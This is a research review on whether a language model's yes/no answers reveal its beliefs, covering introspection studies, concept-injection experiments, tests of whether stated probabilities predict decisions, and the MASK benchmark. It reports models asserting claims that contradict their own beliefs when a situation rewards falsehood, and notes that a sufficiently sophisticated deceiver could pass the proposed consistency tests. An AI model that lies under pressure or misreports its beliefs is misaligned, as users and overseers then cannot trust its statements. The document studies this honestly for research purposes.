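A probe reads a model's hidden states from outside, but the model doesn't need to search those states for a stored belief to answer "yes" to "Is it true that metals conduct electricity?" The question is about metals, so the model can answer it from what it has learned about them, without representing anything about itself. Its "yes" still reveals a belief in the operational sense, much as someone who says "It's raining" reveals what they think about the weather without mentioning their own mind.

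The question "Do you believe that metals conduct electricity?" is about the model, so it seems to call for introspection. Introspection means reporting on one's internal states through a process that depends on those states and not only on the visible input. Philosophers disagree about whether even people answer such questions by introspection.

### How people know what they believe

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people answer "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" by considering the same things as they would for "Will there be a third world war?". They think about the state of the world, not the state of their minds. In the first half of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Alex Byrne develops this into a general account of how people know their own beliefs. On this "transparency" account, they make an inference with one premise:

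*p*. Therefore, I believe that *p*.

A person who reasons from a claim to the conclusion that they believe it will almost always be right, because drawing a conclusion from a premise involves believing the premise. As an ordinary argument, though, the inference is very bad, since plenty of things are true that nobody believes. It works even for false beliefs. Someone who trusts a fortune-teller's promise that they will meet a beautiful stranger can correctly conclude that they believe it. Because the inference is reliable only for one's own beliefs, it also explains why people know these in a way that nobody else can, without any inner sense that scans the mind.

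If this account is right, a model that answers "Do you believe that *p*?" by working out whether *p* is true is doing what people do. That question and "Is *p* true?" should then get similar yes-scores, and the similarity would not be evidence that the model had inspected its hidden states. The answers should differ mainly when the model has no view. As Byrne notes, a person can answer "I don't know" when asked whether *p* is true and "no" when asked whether they believe it.

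They may also differ because some models deny having thoughts at all. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, asked models about their internal states and needed a separate category for such replies. "Is it true?" is less likely to provoke this denial, so it is the safer wording for a self-query.

Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, raises an objection to the transparency account that matters more for self-querying: considering whether *p* is true can create a belief instead of revealing one. Asked "Do you believe that it is raining?", someone with no opinion may look out of the window, see rain and answer "yes". The answer is true, but only because they formed the belief after hearing the question. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them.

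To learn what they already believed, people must rely on information they already have. Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they will immediately say there are none, without needing new evidence. Gertler allows that this may count as a belief they held all along.

A model in a fresh context without a search tool cannot gather new evidence about a claim, so an immediate "yes" is reasonable evidence that it already believed the claim. The evidence is weaker if the model first reasons in writing or sees the original argument for the claim, since either could create the belief.

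Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, also connects the two questions. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. If a model answered "yes" to "Is it raining?" and "no" to "Do you believe that it is raining?", its answers together would amount to asserting that sentence.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested how 12 models judge these sentences when an imaginary speaker, Robin, says them. Like people, the models judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. The models also distinguished asserting a sentence from reading it aloud. When Robin was only reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet before adding "but I don't believe that", the share of answers accepting the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with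 reasoning and by 40 without it.

The models did not seem to reach these verdicts by thinking about Robin's state of mind. They rated how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each of 12 situations, and separately judged which situations Robin could be in after saying it. The two sets of answers often conflicted. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. These judgments are about Robin's beliefs, not the models' own, so they are only indirect evidence about introspection. But they suggest a model could avoid Moorean answers about itself by following a rule it had read, so avoiding them would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

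### What would count as introspection?

A model can also describe itself correctly by drawing conclusions from visible text. For example, after writing a sentence, a language model can sometimes tell whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen, was high or low. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, describe a test of this by Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and one asked for a "factual" sentence reported a low one. A different model that saw the same text could guess the temperature just as well. There was therefore no sign that the reports were based on anything beyond the style of the sentence.

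*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) proposes two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection. The first, privileged access, requires the model's report to depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The temperature reports fail this condition.

The second condition, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation that is about another representation. Every output of a language model depends on its hidden states, so dependence alone is not enough. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its representation of the review's sentiment, but this would not count as introspecting on that representation. Singh and colleagues also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations (the numbers in a hidden state) grow too large. The rule could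 be highly accurate without monitoring the state as such. Accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model meets this condition, and researchers also need evidence about how it produces the report.

This is a demanding standard, and Singh and colleagues accept that there are weaker ones. A model that works out its beliefs by Evans's method would introspect in a weaker sense. They question the claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own hidden states.

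The best-known evidence of privileged access comes from self-prediction. In experiments by Binder and colleagues (2024), a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The second model had the same records, so they cannot explain the first model's advantage. However, the researchers had trained the models for this task, and they noted that a model might succeed by simulating its own processing. To predict whether it would accept a claim, it could consider the claim and report the answer it reached. This method, which is close to Evans's, gives the model access that an outsider lacks but does not require it to represent its own representations.

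A model might also predict itself better than another model does just because the two are so different. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), by Song, Hu and Mahowald, took this into account and tested models that had no special training for the task. It compared what models said about language with the probabilities the same models assigned to text. A model's statements fit its own probabilities better than they fit other models' probabilities, but the similarity between models explained most of the difference. This is evidence against a general ability to report linguistic knowledge by introspection. It does not contradict Binder and colleagues, since training may have given their models an ability that the others lacked.

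### Predicting labels taken from hidden states

A more direct test takes a measurement from a model's hidden states and checks whether the model can predict it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on sentences describing good and bad behaviour, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" and the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved". They labelled each sentence according to which of two groups its probe reading fell into. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Its success seemed to show that it could read the relevant part of its own hidden states.

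But the labels largely followed the morality of the sentences, so a model could also succeed by judging whether each sentence described good behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed this cue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe. The new probe still measured something definite in the hidden states, but it no longer matched an obvious property of the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

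Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels based on the main ways in which hidden states vary, rather than moral ones. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels from the lists of numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. With the same number of examples, the classifiers did at least as well as the models. The models could therefore have relied on the text alone, although this doesn't prove that they did. The failure with shuffled labels also doesn't prove that models have no access to their hidden states, because they might be able to report some properties but not an arbitrary one.

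A version of this test by Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, is closer to self-querying because it concerns conflicting beliefs. They gave models false statements such as "The capital of France is New York" and then asked for the capital. As the model reasoned, the researchers repeatedly copied its hidden states into a separate prompt that asked the model to describe whatever the copied state represented. If the description mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. The dominance of an answer is

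dominance = (number of hidden states that yield the answer) / (number of hidden states checked).

"Belief" has an unusual meaning here. It is a representation that guides the response, whether or not the model accepts it as true.

The researchers sorted the dominance scores into low, medium and high. They showed each model 30 labelled examples and had it predict the label for 810 others. Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers that saw only two names from each example, such as "France" and the false answer, and not the sentence that connected them. The table compares the accuracy of the two:

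| Label to predict | Model | Classifier that saw two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, dominance of the true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, dominance of the false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, dominance of the true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, dominance of the false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Guessing one of three labels at random would give 0.33. The classifiers probably relied on simple facts about the names, such as how common they are. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which could learn from up to 450 examples, while the models had 30. It still shows that much of the information needed for the task was in the names.

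Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues report two results that are harder to explain in this way. When Llama's and Gemma's dominance scores diverged, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. Both models saw the same questions, so a rule that depended only on the text should not favour a model's own labels. They also added a representation of the false answer to Gemma's hidden states without changing the text. Gemma then predicted high dominance for the false answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%, whereas adding an unrelated representation changed little.

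These results suggest that the predictions depend on something inside the model, but they don't establish the second condition. A name may be more familiar to Llama than to Gemma, and that could affect both the dominance of the answer and Llama's prediction of it, without Llama representing its own state. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about the added representation. If the model computes its prediction from the names, changing its representation of a name will change the prediction. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that showing a separate second-order mechanism would require analyzing the model's internal workings.

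Being able to report a state is also different from being able to control it. Aoki and colleagues had four open models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score based on a probe of its hidden states and was told to raise it. The text didn't reveal what the probe measured, which was truth in one of the three experiments. Some models raised the score under some conditions, but the effects were small and inconsistent. This makes it less likely that models can deliberately change a truth probe's reading, at least through this kind of feedback.

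### Noticing an injected concept

Another way to ensure that the evidence is internal is to insert it into the model's hidden states. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds, and asked whether they detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to the hidden states. The prompt was the same with or without an injection, so the models could not have learned of the injection from the text. Claude detected some of the injections and rarely reported one that had not occurred.

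Singh and colleagues accept that this test meets the condition of privileged access, but ask what the models were detecting. Nothing unusual happened in Lindsey's trials except the injections, so a model could do just as well by noticing only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues added trials with an odd prompt and no injection, in which the user told the model "You are obsessed with" some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

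Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had been manipulated. This alone is weak evidence against introspection, since their only other option was to report that nothing had happened. A fairer test added a third option for a manipulated prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result but failed the three-option test. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models cannot introspect, since they note that a system could monitor a state accurately without knowing where it came from.

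Lederman and Mahowald tested whether models that detect an injected concept can also identify it. They used 821 concepts and two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The results depended on which layer received the injection. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported 53.9% of injections, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming the concept. Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one.

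When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Correct guesses came later in the reply than wrong ones, after about 43 words on average compared with about 12 for injections at one layer. When the researchers stopped the injection once the model began its reply, Qwen detected about as many injections as before but named the right concept less often for injections at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened, and that continued injection then pushes them towards talking about the concept.

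Some of the detections may reflect a tendency to say "yes" during an injection. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers the researchers considered most reliable, it reported injections more often than it affirmed either of these claims, so they think some of the detections reflect genuine introspection. Because detecting an injection is separate from identifying it, a model asked about its own claims might register that something is wrong with a premise but still guess wrongly at what it is.

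*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a task that a general tendency to say "yes" cannot solve. The prompt contained ten labelled words, and the researchers either injected a concept into one word's hidden state or changed nothing. The model had to answer immediately with the label of the affected word or "none". On average, Gemma 3 12B found the right word in 66% of trials, Qwen3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 44%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. In trials without an injection, they correctly answered "none" 88%, 89% and 63% of the time, respectively. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well.

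The models located random disturbances of the same size less often than chance, so they were not responding to just any large change. Zou and colleagues also traced how the report came about by looking at attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. One group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which word it named. When the researchers gave the group of 32 heads values from an injection at one word and the later heads values from an injection at another, the model named the second word in 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

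This is the strongest evidence here that some reports depend on particular internal changes rather than on the visible text. Zou and colleagues argue, against Singh and colleagues, that detecting an internal anomaly can itself be introspection. They require the report to depend on the change, to come from inside the model, and not to be a direct translation of the change into an answer. The two groups disagree partly about how demanding the definition should be. Finding the heads shows how information about the change reaches the answer, but that information could still work like the rule that responds to large numbers. Even if a model can locate an artificial disturbance, that doesn't show that it knows why it accepts that metals conduct electricity.

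### Explaining why a premise seems true

If asked why it accepts that premise, a model might write that metals contain electrons that move freely. This is correct, and any model that has learned the physics could write it. But the original "yes" might have come from something else, such as having read the same sentence many times, so the explanation can be correct about metals without being the reason the model said "yes". People have the same problem. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to Nisbett and Wilson's well-known psychological account, in which people notice that something has affected them and then make up a plausible cause.

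In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) require a trustworthy account of this kind to match what the model does and to arise from the process it describes. To test this, they trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for fictional characters, each with five numerical preferences set at random so that the model could not guess them. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might care a great deal about how noisy a washing machine is and hardly at all about its price. The training included only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily each feature counted.

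Early in training, the preferences inferred from the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but at only 0.25 with the preferences it reported. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become able to describe what it had learned, although no one had trained it to do so. Smaller Qwen models learned to make the right choices but not to describe them. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on.

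The researchers then checked whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same character, so that both models chose well but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and how much to its reports. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method distinguishes groups of models better than it identifies individual ones. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose report is right but does not come from the process it describes.

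A similar study of premises would need to establish what made a model accept a claim, then check whether the same thing shaped its explanation. That is harder than recovering five numbers the researchers chose themselves. Until someone does it, a model's account of why it accepts a premise, or how it arrived at one, is best read as a justification that may not describe what happened.

A yes/no check doesn't require the model to introspect. When asked whether "Metals conduct electricity" is true, the model only has to draw on what it has learned about metals, and it can do that without representing the knowledge as its own. Biased wording or a persuasive context can still make the answer misleading, but an inability to introspect is not a reason to discard the answer.

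## Do stated beliefs predict the model's decisions?

If a model answers "yes" to "Is the bridge closed?" and then plans a route over the bridge, its answer conflicts with its decision. Researchers can find such conflicts by comparing outputs, without access to hidden states, so they can test commercial models whose internals are private. The comparison also bears on Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" condition, because a belief should influence more than the answer to a question about it.

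One mismatch proves little, though, because a decision also depends on the model's preferences among outcomes. A model may put the chance of a disease at 20% and still recommend a test, because missing the disease would be worse than testing a healthy person. A useful evaluation therefore has to work without assuming what those preferences are.

### Two conditions on a stated probability

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two conditions of this kind. They describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain disease. In a separate conversation, they give the same description and ask for a decision. They then compare both responses with whether the patient actually has the disease, which they never tell the model.

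The first condition, sufficiency, is that once an observer knows the model's stated probability, learning its decision should not help them guess whether the patient is ill. The second is that the stated probability should guide action, so as it rises, decisions should shift towards those that make more sense for someone who is ill.

Sufficiency follows if the value the model places on each decision depends only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, which is a fairly weak assumption. The patient's age and symptoms can then affect the decision only by changing the model's belief. If the model gives two patients the same 30% chance of being ill, it must be equally likely to treat either of them. It may treat one and not the other, but only at random, so among patients given the same chance, those who are ill are no more likely to be treated.

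Here is an illustrative case with 200 patients, for all of whom the model states a probability of 30%:

| Decision | Patients | Number who are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 100 | 45 |
| Do not treat | 100 | 15 |

Of the 200 patients, 60 are ill, so the stated probability of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated. But the treated patients are ill three times as often as the others, so the model's decisions must have drawn on information in the descriptions that its stated probability did not convey. We can measure this discrepancy by how much knowing the decisions improves predictions of illness. Predicting 0.30 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.21. Predicting 0.45 for the treated patients and 0.15 for the others reduces the error to about 0.19, an improvement of 11%.

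A model can hold an inaccurate belief and report it faithfully. If 60 patients in each group had been ill, the model's 30% would have been badly wrong, but it would have passed the sufficiency test because the decision would have given no further information about who was ill.

The action-guiding condition is easy to state when there are two options, since the model should choose treatment more often as the probability rises. With more options, Yamin and colleagues require the following sum to increase with the stated probability *p*:

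*m*(*p*) = *q*₁(*p*)*d*₁ + *q*₂(*p*)*d*₂ + … ,

where *q*ₐ(*p*) is how often the model chooses action *a* at that probability, and *d*ₐ is how much more valuable the action is if the patient is ill than if they are healthy. Suppose *d* is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0.5 for deferring the decision and 0 for ruling the disease out. A model that chooses these 10%, 20% and 70% of the time has a sum of 0.20. If it chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time when its stated probability is higher, the sum rises to 0.75. Since nobody knows the model's real values of *d*, the researchers check whether any set of values would make the sum increase.

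Passing the sufficiency test does not prove that a model reports its beliefs truthfully. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could pass by stating random probabilities and making random decisions, because neither would contain information about the patient. The action-guiding test helps rule out this case, since random decisions don't shift systematically with the stated probability. But a model that passes both tests could still be misreporting. If it always stated half the probability it acted on, an observer could double the number to recover its real estimate, so the decision would add no information, and its decisions would still shift in the right direction. The researchers accept that their tests would not expose a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

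### How large the discrepancies are

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnostic tasks. Two used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes, and two used specialist-built statistical models of fever and crying in children. For each task they sampled 200 cases and questioned each language model five times. The language models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

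In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's decisions contained information missing from its stated probabilities. The table shows how much knowing the decision reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition.

| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
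| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

The researchers conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That fairly describes the averages, but most of the discrepancy in those models comes from one task, heart disease. On the other three tasks, the decision never improved the prediction by more than 7% for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1. On heart disease, the improvement for DeepSeek-R1 was twice as large as in the example with 200 patients. Someone using a stated probability to explain a model's decision would therefore need to test it on the task in question.

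The action-guiding test gave better results. In nine combinations, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six results were compatible with no shift between some neighbouring probability levels, and one, for Llama on fever, went in the wrong direction.

Sufficiency can fail even when the model's stated probability is exactly what it believes. For example, the model might treat older patients more readily because it gives more weight to missing a disease in them. If older patients are also ill more often, its decisions will carry information about illness beyond the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues count any such preference as part of the belief, because the two can't be told apart from behaviour alone.

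The stated probability may also be a noisy report of a stable belief. When the researchers repeated a question in the same words, the standard deviation of the answers was about 10 percentage points on average. A decision made in another conversation could then provide information about the belief that a single stated probability misses, even if the model reports and acts on the same belief.

The models' stated probabilities were also often inconsistent with one another. If half of the patients matching a description smoke, and a model gives smokers a 20% chance of disease and non-smokers 10%, it should give 15% when it doesn't know whether a patient smokes. The models' errors on this test were typically larger than those of a statistical method trained on the true probabilities. No model was consistently the best, and models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well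 on this one. A model can therefore act fairly consistently on estimates that break the rules of probability.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen responses

To allow for noise, Smolin and Wilder infer a model's belief about each case from 16 responses, only one of which is the stated probability. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, deciding whether a Werewolf player secretly belongs to the other side, and forecasting which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result.

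Three of the 16 requests asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, such as whether to recommend screening. The remaining 12 expressed each of four probability thresholds in three ways. For example, the model might be told to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person, or offered a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. These all call for the same decision, because a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking when the probability exceeds 1/(*r* + 1), which is 20% here.

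The researchers assumed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the responses to a case. For each kind of decision, the probability of choosing the action is

Pr(action) = σ(α + β log(*z* / (1 − *z*))),

where α and β are the same for every case and β is positive. The model is equally likely to act or not when *z* reaches σ(−α/β), and a larger β makes the change around that point sharper. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, the threshold is 20%. The model then acts about 75% of the time if *z* is 0.3, and 16% of the time if *z* is 0.1.

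To test this, the researchers estimated *z* for new cases from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions to predict the reports. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of responses correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions, so the researchers found no sign that these models used different beliefs for different requests.

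A single request for a numerical probability predicted the model's decisions nearly as well as the full set of responses. In the best models, it captured over 90% of the predictive performance above chance. If all the other responses together ranked 90% of pairs correctly, the number alone would rank at least 86% correctly. In weaker models, the number measured the model's belief less well, and the belief itself was less closely related to the model's decisions.

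Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent decisions, often needing a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was a bet than when the prompt gave a threshold. Their responses still tended to rise and fall with the same hidden number, but they did not apply the instructed threshold to it accurately. These framing effects largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model examined in detail.

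Every prompt included an instruction to write the reasoning first. A capable model could therefore write down a probability each time and then apply the rule in the prompt, which would make its responses agree. That would still be acting on a belief, but it means the results don't show whether a yes-score taken from an immediate answer, as in Entailer, would predict decisions equally well.

### Beliefs that differ between runs

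About half of the variation in a model's probability estimates came from the reasoning it had already written, so two runs of the same model on the same case can reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder measured this in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, using 30 cases from each domain and five pieces of reasoning per case.

The models' decisions showed the same pattern. Responses given after one piece of reasoning generally predicted other responses given after that piece better than they predicted responses given after a different one. They still had some predictive value across different pieces, so the runs had something in common. It therefore makes sense to say that a model tends to hold one belief about a case and that a particular run has come to hold another.

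Suppose a model is partway through a chain of reasoning. It has written that a patient probably has kidney disease, and it is about to recommend screening. If asked in a fresh context whether the disease is probable, the model might reason differently and answer "no". That answer is evidence of what the model tends to conclude about such patients, but it is weaker evidence of what the interrupted run will do next, because that run will continue from the reasoning already written.

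A researcher can check what the model currently accepts by copying the conversation and asking the question only in the copy, while the original continues. The model will still have its usual bias towards claims in its own turn, but asking in a fresh context would leave out the reasoning. If the answers from the copy and a fresh context differ, the reasoning may have changed the model's estimate, and someone still has to check whether the change came from a sound inference or a mistake. The choice of context should matter less for a premise such as "Metals conduct electricity", which the model can judge without working through a case.

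Repeated questions should also go to separate copies. *From Drift to Coherence* had models generate a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question and found that the models' probabilities drifted at first, even though their own earlier answers were not new evidence.

### When bets and stated confidence diverge

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, report much less agreement between what models say and what they do. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely each event was. They then gave the models an imaginary $100 to bet with, at odds set by the site's probability.

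Suppose the odds imply a probability of 45.4% and the model has stated 60%. It should bet on "yes". To maximize its expected winnings it should stake the full $100. If extra money matters less to it the more it has (logarithmic utility), the best stake is

$100 × (0.60 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) ≈ $27.

A bet on "no" would contradict the stated 60% in either case. The side a model bet on matched its earlier confidence at most 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models bet against their own estimates more than half the time. Nearly all the models had bet on the correct side in a practice test with a fair coin, so misunderstanding betting is unlikely to be the main reason for the mismatch.

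Some reversals could come from noise. If a model states 47% and the odds imply 45%, a small change in its estimate is enough to change the correct side. Treating the odds as evidence about the event can't alone explain a reversal, because a model that moved its estimate part of the way towards the odds would still be on the same side of them. The betting prompt may also have influenced the choices, since it included a worked example of a bet on "yes". Each model chose similar sides under both ways of valuing money, which could mean that it tended to follow the example or that it had a stable estimate different from the one it stated.

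Pal and colleagues also applied a stricter standard than Smolin and Wilder. If the odds justify accepting a bet above 33% but a model accepts only above 50%, it wrongly declines when its estimate is 40%. Pal and colleagues would count that as an inconsistency, while Smolin and Wilder would fit a threshold of 50% and could still predict the model's choices almost perfectly. The models in the two studies also differ in age and strength, and Smolin and Wilder found large differences between strong and weak ones. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A stated probability can help predict a model's decisions even when the model does not follow the rule that would make them rational.

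In a test closer to self-querying, Pal and colleagues asked models whether their own answers to questions were true, which gives a yes-score. Separately, they told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A consistent model should keep its high-scoring answers more often than its low-scoring ones. On a scale where 1 means that the rate of keeping answers always rises with the score and 0 means no relationship, GPT-4o reached 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Three smaller open models averaged 0.41, with Llama 3.1 8B at only 0.04. For these three models, how often they repeated an answer across 100 attempts was a better predictor than the yes-score of whether they would keep it, averaging 0.61.

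In Pal and colleagues' experiments, better calibration was only weakly associated with more consistent behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.17. They suggest that the confidence measures may miss the belief a model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed degree of belief to measure. They think both are probably true to some extent.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

GPT-4o's decisions fit its confidence better when it has to choose between answering and abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,000 factual questions with four options and measured its confidence as the calibrated probability of the option it chose. They then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and was more likely to abstain when its original confidence was lower.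 It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. In all four models tested, the confidence the model stated in words helped to predict abstention even after controlling for the probability of the chosen option.

The researchers also shifted Gemma 3 27B's hidden states along a direction associated with confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is causal evidence that the direction affects abstention. But the direction may represent the inclination to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers found it by comparing cases in which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with cases in which it did not.

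In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUC. The gap was about as large in models that reasoned in writing before answering.

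A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. For example, a model that withholds every answer below 70% confidence decides entirely by its confidence, even though some answers above 70% are wrong. Kumaran tested this explanation on four models that answered without written reasoning, by removing the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from the probabilities of the answer options. What remained still predicted the decision (median AUC 0.64) but not correctness (median AUC 0.49). Stated confidence therefore seems to include a willingness, not based on evidence, to stand by an answer.

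If this carries over to premises, a model's high stated confidence in a premise may be better evidence that the model will rely on it than that it is true. This is compatible with the clinical results. Yamin and colleagues found that decisions can contain information about the truth that stated probabilities lack. Kumaran found that stated confidence can help predict decisions for reasons that have little to do with the truth.

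### What coherent behaviour leaves open

Most of this evidence concerns numerical estimates and single decisions. But a premise is often a general claim that no obvious decision depends on, and an agent on a long task makes many decisions that affect one another. A researcher can sometimes construct a decision that depends on the premise, for example by asking the model whether to push a live cable away with a metal rod or a dry wooden pole. A model that chooses the pole acts as if metals conduct electricity, but it may only be repeating familiar safety advice. The test would therefore need several unrelated decisions that depend on the same fact.

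Coherent behaviour also does not directly show how the model represents risk internally. One representation of a patient's risk might produce all 16 responses, or separate processes might produce responses that agree because training rewarded accurate answers to each kind of question. An interpretationist need not distinguish between these possibilities, but a representationalist would still need to know whether anything inside the model plays the role of *z*.

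Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a probe to predict the value of *z* inferred from a model's decisions rather than the correct label, including in cases where the model is wrong. If changing the hidden state along the probe's direction then shifted both the stated probability and the decisions, that would be evidence that a shared representation influences them.

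## Can a model say yes to something it does not believe?

Under the operational definition, it cannot, because a model believes whatever it answers "yes" to. On a stricter view of belief, it can, and the evidence would be a conflict between its answer and what it says in other circumstances, how it acts, or what a probe reads from its hidden states. Researchers have looked for such conflicts where something other than the claim favours a particular answer, such as pressure, a role the model is playing, or training that taught it what to say.

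### Pressure from the situation

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, collected 1,500 situations that give a model an incentive to state something false, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the model about the claim three times in neutral conditions, for example whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo.
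2. If the claim is a yes/no matter, ask two related questions as well. If the answers conflict, record that the model has no belief.
3. In a separate conversation, put the model in the situation that favours a false statement.
4. Have another language model work out what position, if any, each response takes on the claim.
5. Count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the belief. Evasive replies and cases without a belief do not count as lies.

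In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt gives the model the relevant fact and encourages it to say something else. For these examples, the researchers skip the neutral questions and assume that the model believes the fact in the prompt.

This design separates lying from being wrong. A model that always says the zoo has living mammoths is inaccurate, but it doesn't lie when it repeats this under pressure. Ren and colleagues also left out prompts that cite new evidence, since those might change what the model believes.

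The table shows results for four of the models, as percentages of all examples. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out the cases where the model was evasive or had no belief.

| Model | Contradicted its belief | Stated its belief | Neither | Contradictions among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 67 |
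| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 49 |

The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B therefore scores 87% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73%, even though Llama contradicted itself more often when it had a belief and took a position. This scoring method also complicates the finding that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores (a rank correlation of −0.60). Excluding cases where the model had no belief weakened that correlation but did not remove it.

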